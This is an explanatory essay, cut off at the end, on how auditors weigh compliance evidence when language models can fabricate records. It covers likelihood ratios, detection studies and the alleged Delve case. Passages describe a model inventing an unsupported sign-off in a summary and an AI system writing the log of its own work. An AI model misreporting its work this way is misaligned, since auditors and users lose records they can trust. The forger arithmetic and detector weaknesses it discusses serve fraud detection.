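# Assurance practice when compliance evidence may be generated by language models

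## What auditors do with documents

Assurance is an independent examiner's conclusion, based on evidence, that someone else's claim meets set criteria. For example, a company claims that its accounts are accurate, or that only authorized staff can access customer data, and an outside examiner checks the claim and reports on it. Investors, customers and regulators rely on these reports because they usually cannot inspect the company themselves.

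Much of the evidence auditors examine consists of documents, such as invoices, minutes, access lists, training logs and screenshots, and most of these come from the organisation being audited. This has always made forgery possible. Language models, the AI systems that write text on request, can now produce convincing documents of this kind at almost no cost, whether or not the events they describe took place. How much this damages an audit depends on what auditors use the documents for.

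### The parties, and who reads the evidence

Every assurance engagement has three parties: the audited party, which is the organisation whose claims or procedures are examined; the auditor, who examines them; and the user, who relies on the auditor's report. Either the audited party or the user may hire the auditor, according to *Three-party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. ICAEW's *The five elements* explains that the work counts as assurance only if at least one user is someone other than the audited party.

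Auditors give two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, defines both. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the controls worked. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement, meaning one big enough to matter to a user.

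Access to the underlying records varies a good deal. US public companies must by law have an independent auditor examine their financial statements every year. The auditor checks a selection of the supporting evidence, or "on a test basis", according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Investors read the auditor's opinion but never see the invoices. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of these auditors, inspects the audit firms, and its inspectors may read part of the auditor's file.

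For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines the controls of a service company, typically one that stores or processes other firms' data. Controls are the procedures the company runs to prevent or catch failures. The report covers security and sometimes also availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report covers how they operated over a period, usually several months. Customers receive a description of each test and its result, but not the records behind it. The PCAOB does not oversee this work, according to *Beyond compliance* (2025), a marketing paper from KPMG, a large firm that sells SOC reports. A related report, SOC 1, covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG says financial auditors now often use it instead of testing they once did themselves. A false record at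 a payroll processor can therefore end up supporting the audit opinions on its customers' financial statements.

In ISO certification, an auditor from a certification body checks an organisation against an international management standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, by reading policies and records and interviewing staff. The body then issues a certificate, and normally carries out yearly checks and renews the certificate after three years. Customers often see only the certificate. In a regulatory inspection, a government inspector reads the records directly, for example in a drug factory, and the agency that makes the findings also relies on them.

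### Evidence and procedures

An audit opinion needs sufficient and appropriate evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. A list of user accounts from March has little relevance to a claim about June. Reliability is how far the auditor can depend on the information. The standard generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, and the auditor has to test either those controls or the information's accuracy and completeness.

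Another rule is that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so twenty screenshots from a doubtful folder are little better than five. This rule is directly relevant when evidence is easy to fabricate.

Auditors have a short menu of procedures, and they differ in how much they lean on the audited party's paperwork.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Dependence on the audited party's documents |
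|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people, in speech or in writing | None, but the answers usually come from the audited party's staff |
| Inspection | Examines records, or physically examines an asset | High for records, low for a physical asset |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a process | Low, though it covers only that moment and people may behave differently under watch |
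| Confirmation | Gets a written reply directly from a third party, such as a bank | Low |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | High, since the figures usually come from the audited party |
| Reperformance | Carries out the control again independently | Varies with where the inputs come from |

The PCAOB also lists analytical procedures, in which the auditor checks whether related figures, such as payroll and headcount, are plausibly consistent. These figures also tend to come from the company.

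Inquiry, or asking company staff, is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Auditors rely heavily on inspecting records, and KPMG ranks inspection and reperformance as generally more persuasive than observation and inquiry. That ranking makes sense as long as a record is hard to produce without the event it describes. If a record takes no effort to invent, watching a manager do the job for ten minutes may be better evidence than a year of sign-off sheets, since it at least shows that somebody there knows how to do it.

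### One access review, from event to opinion

For example, a payroll-software company that wants a Type II SOC 2 report for the calendar year might have a quarterly access review as one of its controls. Managers check who has access to the main database and remove anyone who no longer needs it. Attackers can otherwise get in through the old accounts of people who have left or changed jobs. Security Boulevard's *SOC 2 Controls* (2022) describes a requirement to log each review and fix any problems it finds. A fabricated record (a record of an event that did not happen) can enter at every stage between the review and the report.

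1. The account list. In late June an administrator exports a list of everyone with access. EY's *Identity and access management* calls for a comprehensive and accurate inventory here, because managers cannot question an account they never see. Someone could drop awkward accounts from the list, or make up the whole list later.
2. The review. Managers go down the list, mark three accounts for removal and sign. A signature can exist with no review behind it, and a language model can add just the remarks a careful manager would leave, such as a note that a contractor's engagement ended on the 14th.
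3. The follow-up. The administrator disables the three accounts and closes three tickets. Tickets and screenshots are as easy to invent as remarks, and an account can stay live behind a closed ticket.
4. The hand-over. Months afterwards the company gathers its files for the auditor, often through a compliance platform, which is software that collects, drafts or organises audit evidence. This is when somebody notices that the June review is missing, so it is probably when the temptation to backdate one is greatest.
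5. The sample. The auditor picks which quarters to test from a list of reviews that the company supplies, and that list may include reviews that never took place.
6. The test. The auditor inspects the files, asks the administrator about them and perhaps compares the accounts with a list of leavers from the personnel department. That list also comes from the company. The auditor then writes down that the test found no exceptions, and this note could itself be a fabrication, if the auditor never did the test.
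7. The report. The opinion goes to customers as a file, which somebody could alter or forge outright.

Auditors test small samples of monthly and quarterly controls. Linford & Co, an American firm that specialises in SOC examinations, tests three months of a monthly control and treats any deviation in so small a population as a failure. Evidence of practice for quarterly controls is thin, but one practitioner, commenting on Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*, reported testing two of the four occurrences. If the company skipped one quarterly review and the auditor picks two quarters at random, the chance of picking the missing one is one in two. If a good forgery fills the gap, picking that quarter no longer shows whether the review took place.

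Auditors do find failures of this control at honest companies. In an internal analysis of more than 2,000 SOC reports, EY found that access to systems accounted for 52% of the deviations in SOC 1 reports and 40% of those in SOC 2 reports. In many of those cases, the auditor presumably saw the failure because the company's own records showed it or because a record was missing. If a company wrote its records to suit the auditor, the auditor would find neither the recorded failure nor the gap.

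Auditors can use statistical sampling to test controls that run hundreds of times a year. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, has an example in which the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of up to 5% and finds no failures in 60 items. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 60 random items would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample is decent evidence that the rate is lower.

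But the calculation covers only the chance that the sample misses the bad items, and assumes that the auditor will recognise any that it includes. The PCAOB classes the danger of not recognising them as nonsampling risk, and warns that an auditor who fails to recognise misstatements in the documents may get nothing from the procedure even after examining every item. Testing the documents for all four quarters would therefore not protect an auditor if they were all convincing forgeries.

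### The audit risk model

In a financial audit, evidence about controls has a second use, which is to decide how much other work the auditor must do. Auditors reason about this with the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines four kinds of risk. Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that are materially wrong. Inherent risk (IR) is how prone a claim is to material misstatement before anyone considers controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it. The auditor controls detection risk but can only assess inherent and control risk, which belong to the company.

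Suppose the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, and will tolerate an audit risk of 0.05. Then detection risk may be as high as

DR = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The figure of 0.5 has to be earned. An auditor may set control risk below the maximum only with evidence from tests of controls, and for many controls that means records like the June review. If the auditor cannot rely on those records, control risk goes back to 1, and

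DR = 0.05 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.0625

The auditor must now halve the chance of missing a misstatement, and does so through more substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves rather than the controls around them. Conversely, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), which US government auditors use, allows fewer substantive procedures where controls prove effective.

As a rough illustration of the extra work, suppose the auditor relies entirely on a random sample of ledger entries and wants to find at least one bad entry if 5% of them are bad. Lowering the detection risk from 0.125 to 0.0625 raises the required sample from 41 entries to 55, an increase of about a third, which is inconvenient but manageable.

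The PCAOB cautions that the audit risk model is not a complete mathematical formula, and its inputs are judgements. The PCAOB's worked version also treats the risks as independent and assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. Both assumptions look weak when the same people can fabricate the access review and the invoices behind the ledger entries. Control risk and detection risk then rise together. Increasing the sample from 41 invoices to 55 adds very little assurance if they all come from the same folder, so the additional evidence has to be of a kind the audited party could not have written.

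When evidence about controls is weak, a SOC 2 examiner is in a worse position than a financial auditor. The examiner's opinion is about the controls themselves, so there is no ledger to test instead.

International standards may soon put more weight on such evidence in financial audits as well. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three core standards, covering audit evidence, the auditor's response to risk, and analytical procedures. Australia's standard-setter reports in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026) that auditors would no longer have to perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, and that tests of controls alone would be enough for some lower risks. The proposals would also tighten the auditor's duty to evaluate whether information is reliable, including whether it is authentic, and would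 treat information as audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it. They are still open for comment.

### Four kinds of AI-written record

If a language model wrote up the June access review, the auditor can conclude very little from that fact alone.

The managers may have done the review and then had a model turn their rough notes into clean prose. In that case the record is true, and a test that only detected machine-written text would raise a false alarm. Machine drafting does remove some clues that auditors used to have, such as a particular manager's turns of phrase.

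A record can also be false because a language model made a mistake. For example, an employee might ask a model to summarize the June review. The files contain no sign-off, but the model adds a plausible reviewer and date. The employee uploads the summary in good faith, and the auditor receives a record of a sign-off that nothing in the files supports.

Someone may also have known that the review never happened and asked a model for a record of one. This is ordinary forgery, except that using a model takes less effort and produces a more polished document.

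An auditor may be unable to tell from the document alone whether a fabricated record is a model's mistake or a person's forgery, but the two call for different responses. The PCAOB notes that discovering fraud ordinarily requires broader thought about the implications than discovering an error does. Forgery by someone on the compliance team casts doubt on everything else the team provided, whereas a model's mistake casts doubt on the tool, which may have filled the same gap in the same way for other quarters and for other companies that use it.

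The last possibility is that an AI system carried out the control. It compared the accounts with the staff list, disabled three accounts and logged what it had done. This log is the original record of the work, but reading it more closely will not show whether it is true, because the same system did the work and described it. The auditor needs a record the system did not write, such as the database's history of disabled accounts.

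Language models may also affect how often auditors need to test a control. Auditors have traditionally been willing to test an automated control only once or a few times because they expect unchanged software to keep working the same way. But a language model given the same account list twice may flag three accounts the first time and two the second. The IAASB's August proposals include guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls, and the AUASB asks for views on that guidance in its paper.

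## How much a document proves when fabrication is cheap

Companies that skip an access review usually have no record of one, so a record of the June review supports the claim that it took place. The less often such companies have a record anyway, the stronger the support. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

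### The weight of one record

An auditor who starts with some odds in mind can update them by multiplying:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before seeing any paperwork, the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the June review took place, which is odds of 4 to 1. A company that did the review has a good record of it with probability 0.95, since people sometimes lose files, while a company that skipped it has an equally good record with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so seeing a good record raises the odds to 76 to 1. If convincing fabrication becomes easy enough to raise the 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the same record raises the odds only to 7.6 to 1. Given a good record, the chance that the review never happened rises from about 1 in 77 to more than 1 in 9.

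| Chance of a good record if the review did not happen | Likelihood ratio | Odds after seeing the record | Probability that the review happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 38 to 1 | 97.4% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 7.6 to 1 | 88.4% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

The auditor sees the same document in every row of the table. In the last row, it provides no evidence that the review happened, because a company that skipped the review is as likely to have the document as one that did it.

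The figure of 0.5 is an assumption and may be too pessimistic. It combines the chance that someone at the company is willing to fabricate a record with the chance that they can do it convincingly, and language models mainly affect the second. If only one in ten companies that skip a review would forge the record, the figure would be about 0.1 even with perfect forging tools, and the odds would be a fairly comfortable 38 to 1. But this protection depends on fabrication requiring a person to decide to lie. It would disappear if a compliance platform drafted a plausible record for every control on its list and a busy employee approved the batch.

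A missing record is still strong evidence that the review did not happen. In the original example, finding no record moves the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of the review having happened to nearly 5 to 1 against. When records are easy to fabricate, the odds still fall to 2.5 to 1 against. Auditors will therefore keep catching companies that leave honest gaps in their files, while companies that fill the gaps with forgeries will look better than the honest ones.

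### Five records from one source

For the June review, the auditor may receive the account list, the signed review, the closed tickets, a screenshot and an email thanking the managers for finishing on time. If these five records were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.9, their combined ratio would be 1.9 to the fifth power, or about 25. The odds would then be 99 to 1, higher than a single record gave before fabrication was easy.

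That multiplication is valid only if a company that has forged one of the records is no more likely to have forged the others. But someone who asks a language model for a fake sign-off can ask for the tickets and the email in the same request. If the five records always come as a set, the first has a ratio of 1.9 and the other four add nothing, so the odds stay at 7.6 to 1.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose a company that has forged one record forges each of the others with probability 0.9, while a company that did the review still has each genuine record with probability 0.95. Each extra record has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, and the five records together have a ratio of about 2.4. The four extra records raise the auditor's confidence from 88% to 90%. This is the arithmetic behind the PCAOB's rule that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

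A large, consistent file was stronger evidence when forgers worked by hand than it is now. Each extra document took effort and gave the forger another chance to get a date or an account number wrong, although records forged by one person were never fully independent.

### The forger's calculation

For someone who cares only about money, forging a record pays if

(1 − p) × G > C + p × L

where G is the gain from getting away with it, C the cost of making the forgery, p the chance that someone exposes it, and L the loss that follows exposure.

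Suppose a company would lose a contract worth $20,000 in profit if its SOC 2 report showed a missed review, and would lose $100,000 if the auditor exposed a forgery. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected gain from forging is $18,000 and the expected loss is $10,000, so forging pays if it costs less than $8,000. Faking a sign-off sheet cost far less than that even before language models. If the chance of exposure is above one in six, forging does not pay even when it is free. For a single document, the cost of production therefore hardly affects whether forging pays, and language models make a difference only if they lower the chance of exposure.

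Language models probably make convincing evidence easier to fabricate, because they can supply detail and tailor it to the company. A template might produce "access reviewed, no issues". A model given the company's staff list and system names can add that a contractor kept access to a test database for nine days because the ticket went to the wrong queue. Readers tend to take small, dull, slightly embarrassing details like this as a sign that somebody carried out the review.

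The time it takes to produce documents does matter when there are many of them. A company with 40 monthly controls needs 480 records a year. At twenty minutes each, forging them by hand takes 160 hours, and performing the simpler controls would take about as long as forging their records. Auditors have had some protection because performing a small control was often the easiest way to get a record of it, but a model could draft the whole set in an afternoon.

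Consistency across documents seems to have become easier to fake, but more slowly than appearance has. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to replace the account holder's identity in 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, producing 134 forged PDFs for three fictitious loan applicants. The agents preserved the fonts and layouts but left account numbers and taxpayer numbers inconsistent. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong arithmetic is the main giveaway in AI-generated receipts. Neither flaw looks hard to fix, since a forger can reuse one replacement number throughout or ask a model to check the sums before sending the file.

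The penalty for forgery is the same when a language model is involved, but someone caught with a fabricated review can now blame the software. Because models do invent sign-offs by mistake, the auditor may find that excuse hard to disprove.

### Forgery before language models

An obvious objection is that forgery is old, and anyone could download a sign-off template long before language models existed. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) reports that France's national health insurer stopped €49 million of fraud involving falsified sick-leave certificates in 2025, and notes that free online editors are enough to alter a PDF. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the London-listed accounting firm MHA, reports no widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. The same article mentions that Google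 searches for "AI receipts" rose 340% between September and November 2025, but some of those searches may have come from worried employers.

Shaunak's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an auditor would not notice successful forgeries. But the objection that the 0.05 in the first row of the table is too low has some force. If companies that skipped a review could produce a passable sheet three times in ten even before fabrication became easier, the old likelihood ratio was about 3.2, and easier fabrication lowers the auditor's confidence only from 93% to 88%. The objection is probably right about ticked boxes and one-line approvals, which means auditors were already overrating those records.

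Long narrative records, such as the minutes of a risk committee or the investigation of a security incident, lose the most weight as evidence. Auditors had most reason to trust these records because they used to take some knowledge to write. A template produces the same minutes for every company, which anyone who sees two sets will notice, but a model can write different minutes for each, including arguments about that company's own suppliers.

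### Detection and the base rate

Auditors can also test a document for signs of fabrication. A flag from the test is further evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the share of fabricated documents that the test flags divided by the share of genuine documents that it flags. If a test flags 90% of fabricated documents and 5% of genuine ones, the ratio is 18.

Suppose an auditor runs a test for fabrication on 1,000 documents, of which 10 (1%) are fabricated. The test flags 9 of the 10, along with 5% of the 990 genuine documents, which is about 50. Only about 15% of the flagged documents (9 of 59) are fabricated. The auditor then has to question about 50 genuine documents, and the test has still missed one fabrication.

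A flag from this test still justifies looking further, since it raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to 15%, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. When few documents are fabricated, the false-alarm rate largely determines how likely a flagged document is to be one of them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that users set a "policy cap", a limit on the error rate they will tolerate, before they choose a detector.

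### AI-text detectors

The best text detectors now rarely mistake ordinary human prose for AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found no false alarms when it tested an earlier version of Pangram on 495 human passages.

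Detectors of machine-written text differ widely in accuracy. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares an open detector with Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period. The open detector flagged 1,593 of them, almost all apparently by mistake, and Pangram flagged 2. Outside English, Pangram caught 71% of the machine-written texts in a benchmark and the open detector caught 36%. Accuracy also depends on the material. Jabarian and Imas measured false alarm rates below 1% for Pangram and two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they did their research. Epoch AI's figure for Originality.ai was 4%, mostly because the detector flagged published fiction from before ChatGPT.

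Detectors miss more machine-written text when the model has examples to imitate. Epoch AI gave three language models five genuine passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific prose, the driest of the three genres tested, they missed between 24% and 29%. When the models had no examples, each detector missed 1% or less. A company that has last year's genuine reviews on file already has the examples it would need to imitate its own managers' writing.

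Audit records are also hard to judge with these tools. Epoch AI's passages ran to about 500 words and the documents in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751, whereas a reviewer's remark on an access list may be a dozen words long. Many honest records also combine human and machine writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-alarm rate on essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

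### Why AI authorship does not show falsity

In most audits, even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether a document was fabricated. Shaunak says finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations, summaries and technical papers, and they can do this honestly.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 documents are fabricated, all of them by language models, and that honest staff used a model to write up 40% of the other 990. A detector that catches 97% of model-written documents, with almost no false alarms, flags about 394. A model did write nearly all of these, but only about 10, or 2.5%, are fabricated. As evidence of fabrication, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which falls towards 1 as more honest staff use AI. The detector also provides no evidence against a forgery that somebody typed by hand.

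Desai and colleagues offer a partial solution by asking separately who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas 97% of the time. This test might distinguish a manager's rough notes that a model has tidied from a review that a model invented, which is close to what the auditor wants to know. But they did not test it on compliance records, which have little room for ideas. The test would also count a forger who dictates false facts and leaves the wording to a model as the human source of the ideas.

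### Images and screenshots

Much compliance evidence consists of images, and people are bad at judging them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on a mixture of genuine evidence photographs and AI-generated counterparts. On receipts and lists, participants caught 71% of the fakes but also rejected 51% of the genuine items, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Participants often objected to creases and warping, which are normal in thermal paper. The slowest fifth of answers were less accurate than the fastest. Participants were lay people who knew that some images were synthetic, so auditors might do better or worse. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a separate experiment in which people correctly identified documents altered with OpenAI's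 GPT-Image-2 only 50.1% of the time.

Tan and colleagues gave four AI models that can read images the same task of telling fakes from genuine photographs. None of them called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and 6% of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. Asking all four did not help much, because they tended to miss the same images. Detectors, like forged records, can depend on one another. If the models' errors had been independent, about 10% of the fakes would have got past all four, but 39% did.

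Specialised image detectors do worse on documents than on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors, each set to flag 5% of genuine images by mistake. The best caught 73% of AI-generated natural scenes and 59% of AI-generated documents, so a flag on a document had a likelihood ratio of about 12. In a larger test, a detector trained on documents reached 85% average accuracy. But on edited images of documents that were created digitally, the test's closest match to the exports and screenshots in a SOC 2 file, its accuracy was 66% with one editing model and 50%, no better than chance, with another.

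Detectors are improving, at least on some kinds of image. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) presents one with 96% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, though its average score on document benchmarks is 78.7. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could copy the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features, and suggests that people may overestimate the risk of forgery. This finding is less reassuring for evidence such as a screenshot of an admin panel, which has no security features that a forger would need to reproduce.

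### PDF forensics, watermarks and duplicate text

A PDF's fonts, revision history and metadata (such as its creation date and the software used) can expose crude edits. On one falsified sick-leave certificate, Millet and colleagues' software found one doctor's name in the underlying text and a different name on the visible page. But it also rated an unaltered letter a moderate risk, mainly because the letter lacked a type of metadata that many legitimate programs never add. A late creation date is also weak evidence, since honest companies often export their records months after creating them, when the auditor asks for them.

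The tests work much better when the examiner has genuine files for comparison. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns how one issuer normally builds its PDFs. In a trial with two simulated issuers, it flagged all 300 of the simpler forgeries and none of 60 genuine files. Without the issuer's samples, the same checks flagged every file, genuine or forged. The tool missed all 60 forgeries that changed the date using a font already on the page, and the researchers do not expect it to catch anyone with access to the issuer's own system. An auditor could use such a tool on a bank statement, but the audited party itself issues an internal access review and can fabricate one with the same software and fonts as a genuine review.

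Text watermarks are patterns that a model's developer builds into its choice of words so that software can recognise the output later. They are of little help at present. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested three methods on small open models. The detectors missed between 70% and 83% of unaltered watermarked texts, and rewording removed nearly all the marks they did find. One method also wrongly flagged 5.4% of reworded human texts. The high miss rates may be partly due to the set-up, because the paper tested only 30 watermarked texts per method and an earlier study it cites detected 99.8% of unaltered texts with one of the same methods. Even in that study, detection fell to about 50% after moderate rewording. *VOW* (2026) likewise treats a positive result under its own scheme as meaningful only for relatively intact text.

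The lack of a watermark proves almost nothing, because a forger can choose a model that does not add one. A watermark shows that a model wrote the text, but not that the evidence is fabricated, because honest staff may also draft with AI. Image labels have a similar weakness. OpenAI marked GPT-4o images as AI-generated in their metadata, but The Decoder noted that users might be able to remove the label. Signed provenance data is harder to tamper with, but it also helps only if it stays attached to the file.

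Comparing text across clients is a cruder method, but it can be very informative. Two companies that use the same compliance platform may innocently have identical policies, but they should not both report the same incident with the same cause and the same four-hour recovery. Such a comparison can reveal cases like the near-identical reports attributed to Delve, a compliance platform. It requires access to many clients' files, which a large audit firm has but a single customer lacks. It also works best on careless forgeries, because a model can easily reword the same story for each client.

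### What experienced examiners notice

Ren and colleagues gave their forged loan files to three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, one package each. The freelancers knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files. They did an ordinary document review and noted any concerns, including about authenticity. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear", and only 14 (10.6%) included a concern that traced back to an actual alteration.

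All 14 valid concerns the reviewers raised were about identifiers that did not match. Reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases when it lay within one file, but in 5 of 78 when they had to compare two files. They raised no valid concern about the 31 files with no mismatch. They also complained about appearance, for instance that transactions looked cropped, but the genuine statements looked the same.

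The study is small, and the researchers work for or with a company that sells document-fraud detection. All the files were forged, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 and could not call the bank, as a lender might. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about arithmetic in receipts. Their volunteers were better than the AI models at seeing visual flaws, but two of the models were better at identifying the fake receipts, because a wrong subtotal looks like a right one. In both studies, the useful clues came from checking the documents' content, and close inspection of the page added little.

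### Should auditors run forensic laboratories?

Accounting Today's *Auditing in the age of AI fakes* argues that auditors should not validate every digital file in depth, because the audit could become unworkable. It proposes using data analysis to identify the riskiest 2–5% of documents, and suggests looking hardest at areas such as bank statements and the shipping papers that support revenue. *AI generated audit evidence* (2026), from the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, takes nearly the opposite position, that auditors should assume evidence may be synthetic until they have proved it authentic.

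Skills are also in short supply. *Internal auditors fear AI fraud but lack readiness* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of more than 370 senior internal audit leaders, 62% of whom described their teams as unprepared or only minimally prepared to detect AI-enabled fraud. Internal auditors work for the company they examine, so the figure does not describe outside auditors, but there is no obvious reason to expect outside auditors to be much better prepared.

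Some of this testing is no longer expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 documents for AI text at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, though this screening is of limited use when honest companies use AI as well. The most useful checks never needed a laboratory. An auditor can add up the receipt, compare account numbers across files and, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests for payment screenshots, look for the transfer in the ledger. If the company that supplied the screenshot also keeps the ledger, however, a careful forger will have changed both.

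The proposal to concentrate on a few risky documents is sensible, but how odd they look is a poor basis for choosing them. Language models produce records that look normal, so a filter for anomalies will tend to pass good fabrications and flag genuine records that are untidy. It would be better to choose the documents that would do the most damage if false, then check by other means whether the events they record took place. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, told City AM that auditors "may need to be present when key pieces of evidence are generated".

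For the access review, the auditor could watch an administrator pull the database's own history of disabled accounts from a system that the compliance team cannot edit. Suppose a company that skipped the review would have a matching history only 5% of the time. This record then has a likelihood ratio of 19, which is higher than the combined ratio of four fully independent records at 1.9 each. It raises the odds from 7.6 to 1 to about 144 to 1.

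## Cases of fabricated compliance evidence

The best-documented recent accusation of mass fabrication concerns Delve, an American company whose compliance platform prepared other companies for SOC 2 examinations and ISO certification. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve of giving clients records of events that never happened and of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies this. The accusers themselves say AI played almost no part, so the case is better evidence of weak checking than of what language models can do. AI is more clearly involved in faking expense receipts and photographs, usually for much smaller sums.

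### What Delve supplied

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve. The company joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Delve advertised that its AI could make a company compliant in days instead of months.

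The accusers call themselves DeepDelver and say they work for Delve's clients. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) traces the investigation to late December 2025, when hundreds of clients received an email saying that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. Several clients, already uneasy about how little work the process took, compared notes and analysed copies of the files. They admit that one of their companies knowingly adopted inaccurate policies. This admission makes their account of the platform more believable because it reflects badly on them, although anonymity reduces the risk of making it.

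The platform was reportedly a set of forms with most answers already filled in. The form for board meetings came with default minutes covering financial results, risk reports, succession planning and fundraising, and the user had to add the attendees, a date and an approver's name. The company adopted these minutes for a meeting it never held. It also accepted ten ready-made risks as its risk assessment and three ready-made incidents as its security exercise. An auditor would take such records as signs that directors oversaw the business and that staff had thought about threats.

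The company had forgotten to enrol some existing employees before the observation period began. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve then marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete, with identical text for each person. If this is right, Delve itself made the false records, which is harder to explain as a client's misuse of a template.

Becoming "compliant" by using default text in a form took the company about four hours, plus two hours for each employee. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. The default text had therefore already saved most of the labour that a language model could save a forger.

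### The leaked reports

The group obtained 575 files, of which 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. The claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical is based on a text search. DeepDelver took a sentence about endpoint security software from the part of the report that describes the client's systems, and found it in 493 of them. A shared sentence is weak evidence by itself, since firms often reuse standard wording. The exception was the report for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company. Duos Edge had written its own system description, but its report had the same list of controls and the same auditor's conclusions as the others.

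The test results are stronger evidence. The 259 Type II reports in the leak all described the same tests with the same results. In every one, the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing.

An auditor may legitimately write that the response to an incident could not be tested because no incident occurred, but the pattern across clients is implausible. According to all 259 reports, no client had lost a customer or made a significant change among its key staff during the observation period, typically three months. If each company had an independent 10% chance of losing a customer in that time, the probability that none of them did would be 0.9^259, or about 1 in 700 billion. The reports' entry on cybersecurity insurance also discussed the absence of incidents but did not state whether the client was insured,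 which a careful reader should have noticed.

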